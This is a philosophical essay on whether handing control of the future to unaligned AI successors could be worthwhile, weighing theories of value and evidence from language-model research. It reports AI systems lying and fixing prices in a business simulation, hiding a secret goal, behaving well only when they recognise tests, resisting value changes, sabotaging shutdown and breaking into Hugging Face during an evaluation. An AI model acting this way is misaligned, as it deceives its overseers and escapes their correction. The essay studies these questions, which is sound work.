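He thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that he would rather give them control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. One example is a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation much as we evolved on Earth. When pressed for a number, he guessed that the value of what unaligned AIs do would make up for about 25% of what we lose by failing to align them. He warned that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. If v were 25, the break-even point would be 0.8.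 But his guess covers all unaligned AIs, including ones with decent goals, so it is probably too high for those with worthless goals.

In a reply to a comment, Christiano gave a reason for thinking that v is small even if a successor fills the universe with conscious minds. Suppose the successor wants a certain kind of object to exist, and these objects happen to be conscious and have good experiences. He still doubts that this would produce a morally significant amount of good experience, because no one is optimising for it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips, not happy paperclip makers. It would replace its workers with simpler machines without feelings if those could do the job with fewer resources. Once it had turned all the available metal into paperclips, it would have no reason to keep its workers running.

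*On the fragility of values* includes the point that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, although no one is trying to maximise it. Side effects can therefore be large. This one is large because burning fuel is useful for almost everything people want to do, so the question is whether anything good would be as useful to an AI that makes paperclips as fuel is to us.

In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that almost any ambitious plan involves acquiring knowledge and achieving feats of engineering. If these are good in themselves, a successor pursuing such a plan will create some value whatever its final goal is, though probably less than a successor that valued them for their own sake. In their example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob buys books because it is useful to be well read, so Bob ends up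 with far fewer. They accept that goods produced as means to other ends might make the future very good in absolute terms, even if it falls far short of the best.

A contributor to Forethought's *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* makes the same distinction. A future could be worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one and still contain far more joy and discovery than the world has ever seen, and that joy would be no less real. The handover decision, though, depends on the share of the best feasible value that the future achieves. With v at 1, the break-even point is 0.606, almost the same as with v at 0.

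### Satisfied paperclip makers

Barnett thinks it is a mistake to conclude that a civilisation of unaligned AIs will have almost no value just because their goals will be arbitrary. A utilitarian counts the satisfaction a person gets from a luxury wristwatch, though wanting one doesn't seem to him much nobler than wanting to make a paperclip. If AIs felt satisfaction when they made paperclips, a utilitarian should count that too. In a separate post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he goes further and says he would see value in an advanced AI getting what it wanted even if he strongly disagreed with its values, just as he respects the autonomy of humans he disagrees with.

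He also doubts that AIs will want anything as odd as paperclips. Like Carlsmith, he expects the human concepts that AIs learn in training to shape their goals, though he concedes this isn't certain. If he is right, worthless goals are less probable, but v is unchanged.

Barnett also compares unaligned AIs with humans, very few of whom share the total utilitarian goal of filling the universe with happy beings. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures for other purposes, such as food. Many would rather leave wild land alone than build data centres on it that could run immense numbers of conscious AIs. He expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Conscious AIs would then exist if they were an efficient way to produce what people wanted, and the same would be true under unaligned AIs with different tastes.

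Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral. In the handover example, this amounts to setting v at about 40, the same as human control. The break-even point is then 1, so no prior about the successor's goals could make keeping control the better choice. Barnett still supports work on alignment, because unaligned AIs might kill the people alive now.

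A commenter called Ryan, who works on preventing AI takeover, disagrees with Barnett about where value would come from. He expects nearly all the value in either future to come from agents who are deliberately trying to create it. He argues that only a small share of computing power would go to economic production, only part of that would involve anything that matters morally, and what did matter would be much less valuable than minds designed to have wonderful lives. If each of these three reductions left 1% of the value, for example, together they would leave one millionth.

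Barnett answers that wanting to be happy is itself a preference, and that people spend resources on it. He argues that an AI that selfishly gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much happiness as one that an altruist creates to be happy. Ryan agrees that the motive doesn't matter but thinks the number of happy beings does, and a selfish agent has little reason to create billions of others. He also expects current training methods to give AIs preferences about what happens in the world rather than about their own experiences.

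Barnett's answer works for successors that want to feel good, since they would be optimising for happiness. But a hedonist wouldn't call that goal worthless. For successors that want only paperclips, any satisfaction they feel is a by-product, and Christiano's argument still applies.

Another commenter, Rohin, uses a small model to argue that a utilitarian should expect more from humans than from an unaligned AI. In his model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including his own. An AI aligned with humanity gives his values a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI with values drawn at random gives them an expected weight of 1 in 1,000,000. The thousandfold advantage depends on assuming a random draw, the same assumption that weakened the counting arguments about training. If AIs inherit many of their values from human writing, the gap shrinks.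 Barnett objects that future generations of humans will have different values too, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin replies that he still has more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI.

Ryan's argument also assumes that value keeps growing in proportion to resources, which a critic could reject. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, our civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If one millionth of a successor's resources happened to support excellent lives, that would be 20,000 galaxies' worth. v would then be about 0.0001 if value is proportional to resources. But if there is a limit to how much value a civilisation can add, and a single flourishing galaxy comes close to it, v could be close to 100, however much of the rest of the universe was wasted. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views implausible. They also note that if good and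 bad things count separately, each up to its own limit, a small proportion of suffering could ruin the future just as easily.

### Pleasure, preferences and lists

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is the quality of a person's experiences, and preference theorists think it is getting what one wants. Others list several goods, including knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. These theories usually have similar practical implications today because money, health and education make a life better according to all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the implications to diverge once technology can produce beings that are blissful but know nothing, or beings that get everything they want and feel very little.

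A galaxy of successful paperclip makers is such a case, and its value also depends on whether the makers are conscious:

| What makes a life go well | Makers are conscious | Makers are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Positive if pleasure outweighs pain | 0 |
| Satisfied preferences | Positive | Positive or 0, depending on whether a preference counts without consciousness |
| A list of goods | Positive if they have some of the goods, but low if they lack friendship and beauty | 0, or slightly positive if knowledge counts when no one experiences it |

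Suppose first that the makers are conscious and enjoy their work. On all three theories, v can then be positive, but its size depends on how many makers there are. One huge mind that controls every factory might count as a single satisfied individual. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention theories on which adding a life makes the world better only if its total wellbeing exceeds some positive level. If the successor created a happy mind for each task and deleted it a second later, every life might fall below that level, and the whole civilisation could have negative value on such a theory.

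If the successors aren't conscious, a hedonist has to set v at 0 unless they create other minds that can feel. A preference theorist may not have to. Barnett thinks that on this view it shouldn't matter much whether the AI is conscious. Yudkowsky, whose values are closer to a list, writes that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be."

The 100 for worthwhile goals can still hold under this second assumption, because a successor that had no feelings but wanted others to flourish could create conscious beings and give them good lives. Christiano therefore thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences.

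### Suffering as a means to other goals

Side effects aren't always good. According to Forethought, over 70 billion land animals a year now die in factory farms. The farmers don't want the animals to suffer, but keeping them in good conditions costs more. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries.

A successor could also make digital workers suffer. Pain probably evolved because it effectively makes animals avoid damage. If it were also an efficient way to control workers, a successor that cared only about output would have no reason to spare them. The danger grows if very simple programs can suffer, because the successor would be more likely to run vast numbers of them. If digital minds can't be conscious, these workers can neither suffer nor enjoy anything.

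Christiano's argument about side effects also applies to suffering. If accidental happiness is scarce because no one is aiming at it, accidental suffering should be scarce too, and v would be only slightly below 0. But v could be lower for two reasons. Many people think suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. Suffering can also be deliberate, since an agent may threaten to create it to extort resources from a rival who cares about it, and may sometimes carry out the threat.

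Suppose that v is −20. The break-even point falls to 0.5, and a prior of 0.55, on which handing over used to be worth 45, now makes it worth 34. The table gives the break-even point for a wider range of values:

| Value of a future with worthless goals (v) | Keep control if u exceeds |
|---|---|
| 40 | never |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.60 |
| −20 | 0.50 |
| −200 | 0.20 |
| −1,000 | 0.05 |

An advocate of handover who faces a bleak prior of 0.9 would need v to be above 33, which means a galaxy of paperclip makers would have to be a third as good as a future with worthwhile goals. That is far more than Ryan or Christiano would expect from a side effect. The advocate could justify a v that high by adopting a theory on which only satisfied preferences matter, or one that puts a low limit on how much value a civilisation can add.

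Choosing a theory of value is separate from choosing a prior. The maxmin rule takes the utilities as given, so a hedonist and a preference theorist with identical credal sets can reach different verdicts. But priors can differ on whether a successor would be conscious or would use pain to control its workers, just as they can differ on its goals. Someone who gives v a 50% chance of being 20 and a 50% chance of being 0 can set it at 10, which puts the break-even point at 0.67. If the credal set also contains a prior that is equally pessimistic about the goals and certain that v is 0, the rule will use that prior instead. Adding a prior with v at −1,000 makes the case against handover stronger still. Even if that prior gives worthless goals a probability of only 0.1, handing over is worth −10. Barnett concludes that the considerations point both ways. Someone who accepts this can doubt that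 v is 0 but has no grounds for excluding a prior on which v is 0.

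## Can the values of language models rule the priors out?

People can already study today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a successor may well descend from them. If present models have decent and stable values, that might be a reason to reject priors on which successors will probably want nothing worthwhile. Anyone making this argument would have to infer what present models value from what they do, and then infer what successors will value from what present models value.

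### Preferences in forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to say which it preferred, answering only A or B, and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

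Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. If these utilities fit well, a single ranking accounts for most of the model's choices.

The fit improved as models got larger. A model with incoherent preferences might choose a parrot over a holiday, a holiday over a book, and a book over a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open-ended questions without a list of options, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

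Models from different companies also became more alike as they became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training text. Like the consistent behaviour of the CoinRun agents, this is evidence that training does not pick goals at random. It therefore weakens any bleak prior based purely on counting possible goals.

Some of the values the models converged on were bad. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were strongly averse to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they were also less willing to have their values changed. Still, a model that weighs lives wrongly does care about lives, and its goals are very different from counting grains of sand.

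Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that answers like these reveal stable preferences. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries. It favoured some countries over others when a four-point scale forced it to pick a side, but when they used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair. In other experiments, they gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

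This is a serious problem for the ten-to-one figure. It weakens the finding of coherence less, because an awkward question format wouldn't obviously make a model's choices free of cycles or similar to those of another company's model. GPT-4o's perfect neutrality may also be a learned answer, since developers train models not to rank people by nationality. We can't tell from either scale what it would do if it actually had to decide whom to save.

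### Values in use

Another approach is to look at what models do when people use them. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement rather than facts. A Claude model then labelled the values that seemed to influence each response, 3,307 in all. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness.

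These values are desirable in an assistant, but most of them would be useful to an agent with almost any final goal, just as a paperclip company wants its staff to be clear and thorough. Helpfulness is closer to a final goal, though it isn't obvious what it would mean for a successor that no longer had users.

The refusals are more informative. In 3.0% of the conversations, Claude strongly resisted what the user seemed to value, typically when the user wanted something harmful and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". In these cases it appealed to ethical considerations even though this made it less agreeable. It echoed the user's values in only 1.2% of these responses, compared with about a fifth of its supportive ones. Claude did express values such as "dominance" and "amorality", nearly all at rates of around 0.01%, and Huang and colleagues suspected that many of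 those cases were jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. They caution that conversations alone can't fully determine underlying values, and that a Claude model may be inclined to find helpfulness in other Claude models.

Models also tend to give sensible answers about what they would do with much more power. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave the right moral reasons. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani 2025) reports a larger test, using dilemmas based on AIs and robots in science fiction. On 51 questions, a language model agreed with human judgements on 79.4% of the possible actions, and on 95.8% when its instructions included a list of ethical rules.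 The figure for the fictional machines was 21.2%. One question put the model in the position of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. With the rules, it rejected turning the planet into paperclips and approved of asking its creators for guidance.

An adversarial prompt cut agreement to 23.3% when the model had no rules to follow, so the same system could also endorse terrible choices. The questions were fairly easy too, because people agreed on the human-labelled answers. A paperclip maximiser could also know which answer people would approve of.

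Models may also behave less well when they act than when they talk. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It conspired with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This is closer to Christiano's automated PepsiCo than to how Claude behaved in the 308,210 conversations, although the instruction to maximise profit came from the people who set up the simulation.

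### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of further training can change a model's values, whatever they are. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained this way have also expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

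Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and found that training on code wasn't necessary. Training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance caused it at least as effectively, while training on good advice about the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

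The effect also appeared when a model had no bad answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader rewarded wrong answers on a narrow subject, and the model became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify in training, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

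They looked for that representation by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They called the most influential pattern a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Training on about 200 good examples reversed the misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code had caused.

Other researchers have since demonstrated the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and one demonstration needed only a tiny addition to the network. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which cites these results, distinguishes the effect from a jailbreak because the altered model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical advice, 34.5% on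 financial advice and 27.3% on sports advice. The test used 168 questions on other subjects, with eight answers to each.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge caution about such percentages. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge which answers are misaligned, and when Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Harmless but unusual training also produces some misaligned answers, at a rate of 5.88% in a model fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% in one fine-tuned on toilet humour. Rates around 30% are well above all of these, so the effect is probably real, although the studies used different models and judges and aren't strictly comparable.

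This gives some support to a bleak prior. A few thousand examples on one subject undid much of the training that had made GPT-4o well behaved, and a successor's goals will have to survive far more training than that. But the models didn't take up an arbitrary goal, such as counting sand, and most of their answers remained acceptable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the damage is uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong. So what a model can become seems to depend a good deal on what it learned earlier.

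### Characters learned from human writing

Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, offer an explanation, the "persona selection model". A language model first learns to predict text. Predicting what a person will say next requires representing what that person believes and wants, so the model learns to simulate an enormous range of characters, real and fictional. Developers then train it further to be a good assistant, a stage called post-training. They propose that post-training mainly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain what the system does.

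This makes sense of emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code without mentioning them is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that sort of person. Someone who writes insecure code because the user asked for it is just being helpful. When experiments kept the same code but had the user request insecure code, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. The "toxic persona" pattern fits as well, since it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

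When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, its continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded this. The model was probably trained on stories about AIs that want to make paperclips and produced the secret goal typical of such an AI.

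The persona selection model provides the best argument for drawing conclusions about successors from present models. If training builds goals out of human characters, a successor would probably have goals that some human or fictional character has had. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, not from unpredictable alien drives. That supports Barnett's view that training on human writing makes goals like making paperclips unlikely.

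The evidence from language models is less reassuring about cruelty. Human writing depicts many tyrants and sadists, and a successor modelled on one of them could make the future much worse than an empty one. Even a low probability of that outcome counts heavily against handing over to AI successors.

The persona selection model may also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien creature with its own goals, and the Assistant is a mask it could take off. One of their results doesn't fit neatly with the idea that all the preferences belong to the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply.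 When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this experiment, the same network before post-training favoured neither outcome, so post-training had apparently affected even text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice.

The preference was a decent one, but nobody had set out to train the model to rig coin tosses, and developers have limited control over what else their training changes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes shaping the characters of the company's models as "more of an art than a science".

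### How far good behaviour moves a bleak prior

Let E be the observation that a system behaves well in the tests people give it. Suppose for now that this same system will become the successor and keep its goals. If they are worthwhile, E has a probability of 0.9, since even a good system makes mistakes. If W is true, E has a probability of 0.5. By Bayes's rule, a prior of 0.9 for W then falls to

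(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.45 / 0.54 ≈ 0.83.

If a future with worthless goals is worth 0, handing over is now worth about 17 on this prior, still far below the 40 for keeping control.

Rejecting priors that predicted badly doesn't help either, even with a threshold as high as one half. The best prior is certain of worthwhile goals and gives E a probability of 0.9, so the threshold excludes only priors that give E less than half of that, or 0.45. Even the prior that is certain of W gives E a probability of 0.5, so it is not excluded.

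Now suppose that good behaviour is much harder for a system with worthless goals, so that E has a probability of only 0.09 under W. A prior that gives W a probability of w gives E a probability of

0.09w + 0.9(1 − w),

which is at least 0.45 only when w is no more than about 0.56. The threshold excludes every prior above that, and ordinary updating takes the highest survivor from 0.56 to 0.11. Handing over is then worth 89 in the worst case, and the maxmin rule chooses it.

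The table assumes that the credal set starts with every probability for W from 0 to 1, except in the second column, which follows the single prior of 0.9:

| Probability of E if W is true | Prior of 0.9 becomes | Highest prior that survives a threshold of one half | u after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

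With a threshold of 1/10, even an E with a probability of 0.09 under W would exclude nothing, and u would stay at 1. But whatever the threshold, the result depends on how likely a system with worthless goals is to behave well, and the number of good answers doesn't settle that.

With the first set of figures, bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. A failed test has a probability of 0.5 under W and 0.1 otherwise, so it favours W by 5 to 1, while a pass counts against W by only 1.8 to 1. A single failure would raise an optimist's probability for W from 0.05 to about 0.21.

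### Tests that the model recognises

A system with worthless goals might behave well because it knows that people are watching. Let a be the probability that it recognises a test and behaves well for that reason, and let b be the probability that it passes anyway when it doesn't recognise the test. Then

P(E | W) = a + (1 − a)b.

If it passes the 40% of tests it recognises and one in six of the rest, P(E | W) is 0.5, as in the first calculation. For P(E | W) to fall to 0.09, it would have to recognise fewer than one test in ten, even if it failed all the others.

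Models sometimes recognise tests. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's report about one of its 2026 models, notes that the model said more often than other recent Claude models that it thought it was being tested. One set of automated tests suggested the opposite, though Anthropic seemed confident that this result was wrong. Counting such remarks can also miss a model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

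Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and models can learn to behave differently when tested. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. The model then added these notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. The habit was harmless and the researchers instilled it on purpose, but the model learned it just from reading about itself, and the internet contains a lot of writing about AIs that deceive their testers.

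This affects how much weight to give the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also describes the risk as very low, but says it is higher than for earlier Sonnet models. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered that model its best aligned so far by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model may misbehave less often but do more damage when it does.

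These assessments are some evidence against W, but they concern models that developers can still retrain or withdraw. A model with worthless goals could pose little risk under those conditions, since it may not act on its goals until it can get away with it. Developers can no longer retrain or withdraw a model after handing over to it.

### Why a thousand tests are not a thousand pieces of evidence

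If one pass moves a prior of 0.9 only to 0.83, passing more tests would lower it quickly, provided the results were independent. Each pass would favour worthwhile goals by 1.8 to 1, four passes by about 10 to 1, and ten by 357 to 1.

But the results aren't independent, because whatever lets a bad system pass one test may let it pass the next. Suppose that, if W is true, there is a 20% chance that the system recognises every test and behaves perfectly, and an 80% chance that it passes each test separately with probability 0.375. It then passes n tests in a row with probability

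0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375ⁿ.

For a single test this is 0.5, as before. As n grows, the second term vanishes and the 0.2 remains. Suppose also that a system with worthwhile goals has a 0.9 chance of passing the whole series, because if it passes one test it passes them all. The two assumptions have very different effects on a prior of 0.9:

| Tests passed | Prior of 0.9 if results are independent | Prior of 0.9 if 20% of bad systems pass everything |
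|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.67 |

After the first few tests, the only open question is whether the system is one of the 20%, and more tests of the same kind can't answer it. The prior would fall below 0.6 only if that share were under 15%. Most of the disagreement about W is therefore about how likely a worthless successor is to pass every test until it has power. On the bleakest priors, this is nearly certain.

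The evidence in real studies overlaps in other ways too. The 308,210 conversations come from a handful of closely related models that shared most of their training, and another Claude model labelled them. The 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues compared learned from overlapping text. If people write more kindly than they act, all 23 might have learned the same flattering picture of people. A second study with a different design usually adds more evidence than another hundred thousand conversations.

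### Training that has not happened yet

The argument so far has assumed that the tested system is also the successor. But developers will probably train models much more before anyone could hand over the future to them, and much of that training may be reinforcement learning. Networks trained this way can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. They pursue winning very effectively, though the goal didn't come from a human character. Marks and colleagues accept that scaling up this kind of training could give language models goals that don't belong to any character. They add that post-training grew substantially in 2025 and the persona selection model didn't seem to become a worse guide, though they find it plausible that it will become one.

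Such training might, for example, encourage the goal of earning a high score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation* that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation scored them. If this aim was a final goal, it is close to what W describes, because a civilisation devoted to earning high scores could be as empty as one devoted to paperclips. It may instead have been a means to completing the task, in which case it would be much weaker evidence of what the agents would do with a galaxy.

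Gupta and colleagues note that the same behaviour can come from instruction-following, role-play, habits formed by rewards or a genuine internal goal. They describe a study in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like a desire for self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The Hugging Face attack could likewise have more than one explanation. It is also a single striking case from a vast number of uneventful runs, so treating it as one failed test and multiplying the odds of W by five would be a mistake.

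AIs may also design their own successors. Let g be the probability that present models have worthwhile goals, d the probability of W if they do, and e the probability of W if they don't. Then

P(W) = g × d + (1 − g) × e.

Tests of present models can raise g. If they affect P(W) only through g, and d is lower than e, then even conclusive tests can't bring P(W) below d. The break-even point in the example is 0.6, so on a prior with d at 0.7, no amount of good behaviour from present models would justify handing over.

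There are reasons to think d is low. Marks and colleagues note that writing about earlier AI models becomes training text for later ones, so favorable descriptions of earlier models may help make later ones behave well. They also cite a study by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the original training text made the resulting assistant behave better. And if larger models really prefer to keep their values, as Mazeika and colleagues found, they have a motive to build successors that share those values.

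But they might fail for the same reasons people do. Suppose that each generation passes on worthwhile goals with probability 0.95 and that a lineage never recovers once it loses them. After 20 generations, the probability of W would be about 0.64, even if the first generation's goals were perfect. The probability could be much lower if later generations got better at passing on worthwhile goals or could repair earlier mistakes.

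### Evidence that W would make unlikely

To rule out a bleak prior, we need observations that a system with worthless goals would be unlikely to produce, whether or not it wants to look good. Asking more questions about ethics is a poor way to get them, because such a system can easily give good answers.

Researchers could check how reliable the tests are by deliberately training some systems to have and hide worthless goals, mixing these with ordinary systems, and seeing whether auditors who don't know which is which can pick them out. If the auditors flagged 91% of the planted cases and only 10% of the rest, a clean result would have a probability of 0.09 under W and 0.9 otherwise, as in the second calculation. Those probabilities would depend on the planted goals resembling the ones that training produces by accident, because a method that finds goals researchers inserted might miss one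 that formed gradually over a long training run.

Auditors would do better if they could look inside the network, where a system presumably has less control over how it appears. Wang and colleagues could tell their aligned and misaligned models apart by the activity of a "toxic persona" pattern, which sometimes revealed misalignment before the models' answers did. But they found the pattern by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and it represents a kind of villain found in human writing. A goal that reinforcement learning created from scratch might not activate it. Marks and colleagues worry that present tools mostly detect what models carried over from human text, which would make the evidence look more reassuring than it should. Gupta and colleagues add that detectors trained to recognise deception also respond to innocent role-play and to talk of high stakes.

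Experiments on how goals form could also help, because they don't depend on any one system being honest. Someone who believes that models get their goals from human characters can predict how a change in the training data will alter those goals, and someone who expects arbitrary goals would predict something else. If the first person's predictions kept proving correct, including after long reinforcement learning and in models trained by other models, a high value for d would become hard to defend.

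The most direct evidence would be a system giving up real power that it could have kept. Returning control obstructs nearly any worthless goal, so under W a system should rarely do so unless it expects a bigger opportunity later. People could test this with a budget, then a company, and perhaps eventually a city, provided the system had good reason to think it could keep each one permanently. A patient system might still give back the city to get the planet, and testing whether it would give back the planet would be reckless.

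## Can curiosity or complexity rule the priors out?

A system that gives back a city to get the planet is frightening only if it would do something worthless with the planet. Some people think a highly intelligent successor never would. They argue that any highly intelligent agent becomes curious, so that discovery is among its final goals, and that a future shaped by a curious agent has positive value. If both premises were certain, every bleak prior would be mistaken and testing would be unnecessary.

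### Musk's proposal and Schmidhuber's definition

Elon Musk gave the best-known version of this argument in a July 2023 talk about his new company, xAI. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reports that he thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He expected a superintelligence to find humanity much more interesting than its absence, because all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than we are. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Alexander, 2023) quotes Musk's reasons for not programming morality into an AI instead. Someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and he feared that an AI taught to be good could easily become the opposite.

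Musk proposed to build a curious AI, so he needed only a weak form of the first premise, that engineers can make an AI curious if they try. Ruling out bleak priors about successors in general requires the stronger claim that AIs become curious whatever their builders intend.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on a definition of curiosity that is precise enough to build into a machine. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Let L(h) be the number of bits the agent needs to encode its history h. Its curiosity reward is the number of bits it saves by learning:

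reward = L(h) before learning − L(h) after learning.

Suppose a robot's records of falling objects take up a million bits. If it works out the law of gravity, it can store the law and a few details of each fall instead. That might take 300,000 bits, and the robot's reward is the 700,000 bits saved. Watching more apples fall then earns it almost nothing, because it can already compress what it sees. In Schmidhuber's terms, data with a short description are beautiful, but they are interesting only while the description is still getting shorter. He thinks this explains much of science, art and humour, and why he grinned while learning to juggle.

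### Learning without being curious

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the first premise in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to their book. They agree that an agent that never investigated anything would do badly. But an agent can investigate things because the answers are useful, as people do when they read a boring manual. How useful an answer is likely to be is its value of information, the expected gain, by the agent's existing goals, from learning something before acting. If the agent could make an observation with possible results o before choosing an action a, the value of information is

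VOI = Σ P(o) · max E[U(a) | o] − max E[U(a)],

where the sum runs over the results and each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is what the agent can expect if it sees the result and then does whatever looks best. The second is what it can expect if it has to choose now.

Suppose a paperclip maker can build its factory at one of two mines. Mine A has enough ore for 50 million paperclips. Mine B has a 40% chance of holding enough for 100 million and is otherwise empty. Without a survey, the paperclip maker chooses A and gets 50 million. If it could survey B first, it would build there when the survey found ore and at A when it didn't, for an average of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 million. The survey is therefore worth up to 20 million paperclips to the paperclip maker, even if it doesn't value knowledge of geology for its own sake. A survey of the ore's colour would be worth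 nothing to it unless the colour could change where it builds.

Someone might object that curiosity brings benefits nobody could have calculated, as when a person digs up an odd patch of soil for no reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could notice how often pointless-looking investigations have proved useful and set aside time for more of them. They add that human curiosity is a poor guide to useful knowledge, since people enjoyed the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, but students often find the mathematics of real lightning dull.

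Such an agent wouldn't choose to become curious for the pleasures of discovery either, because it would judge the change by its present goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser would. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only titanium cubes. It declines to become happier because it would then make fewer cubes, even though it can foresee that its happier self would never want to change back.

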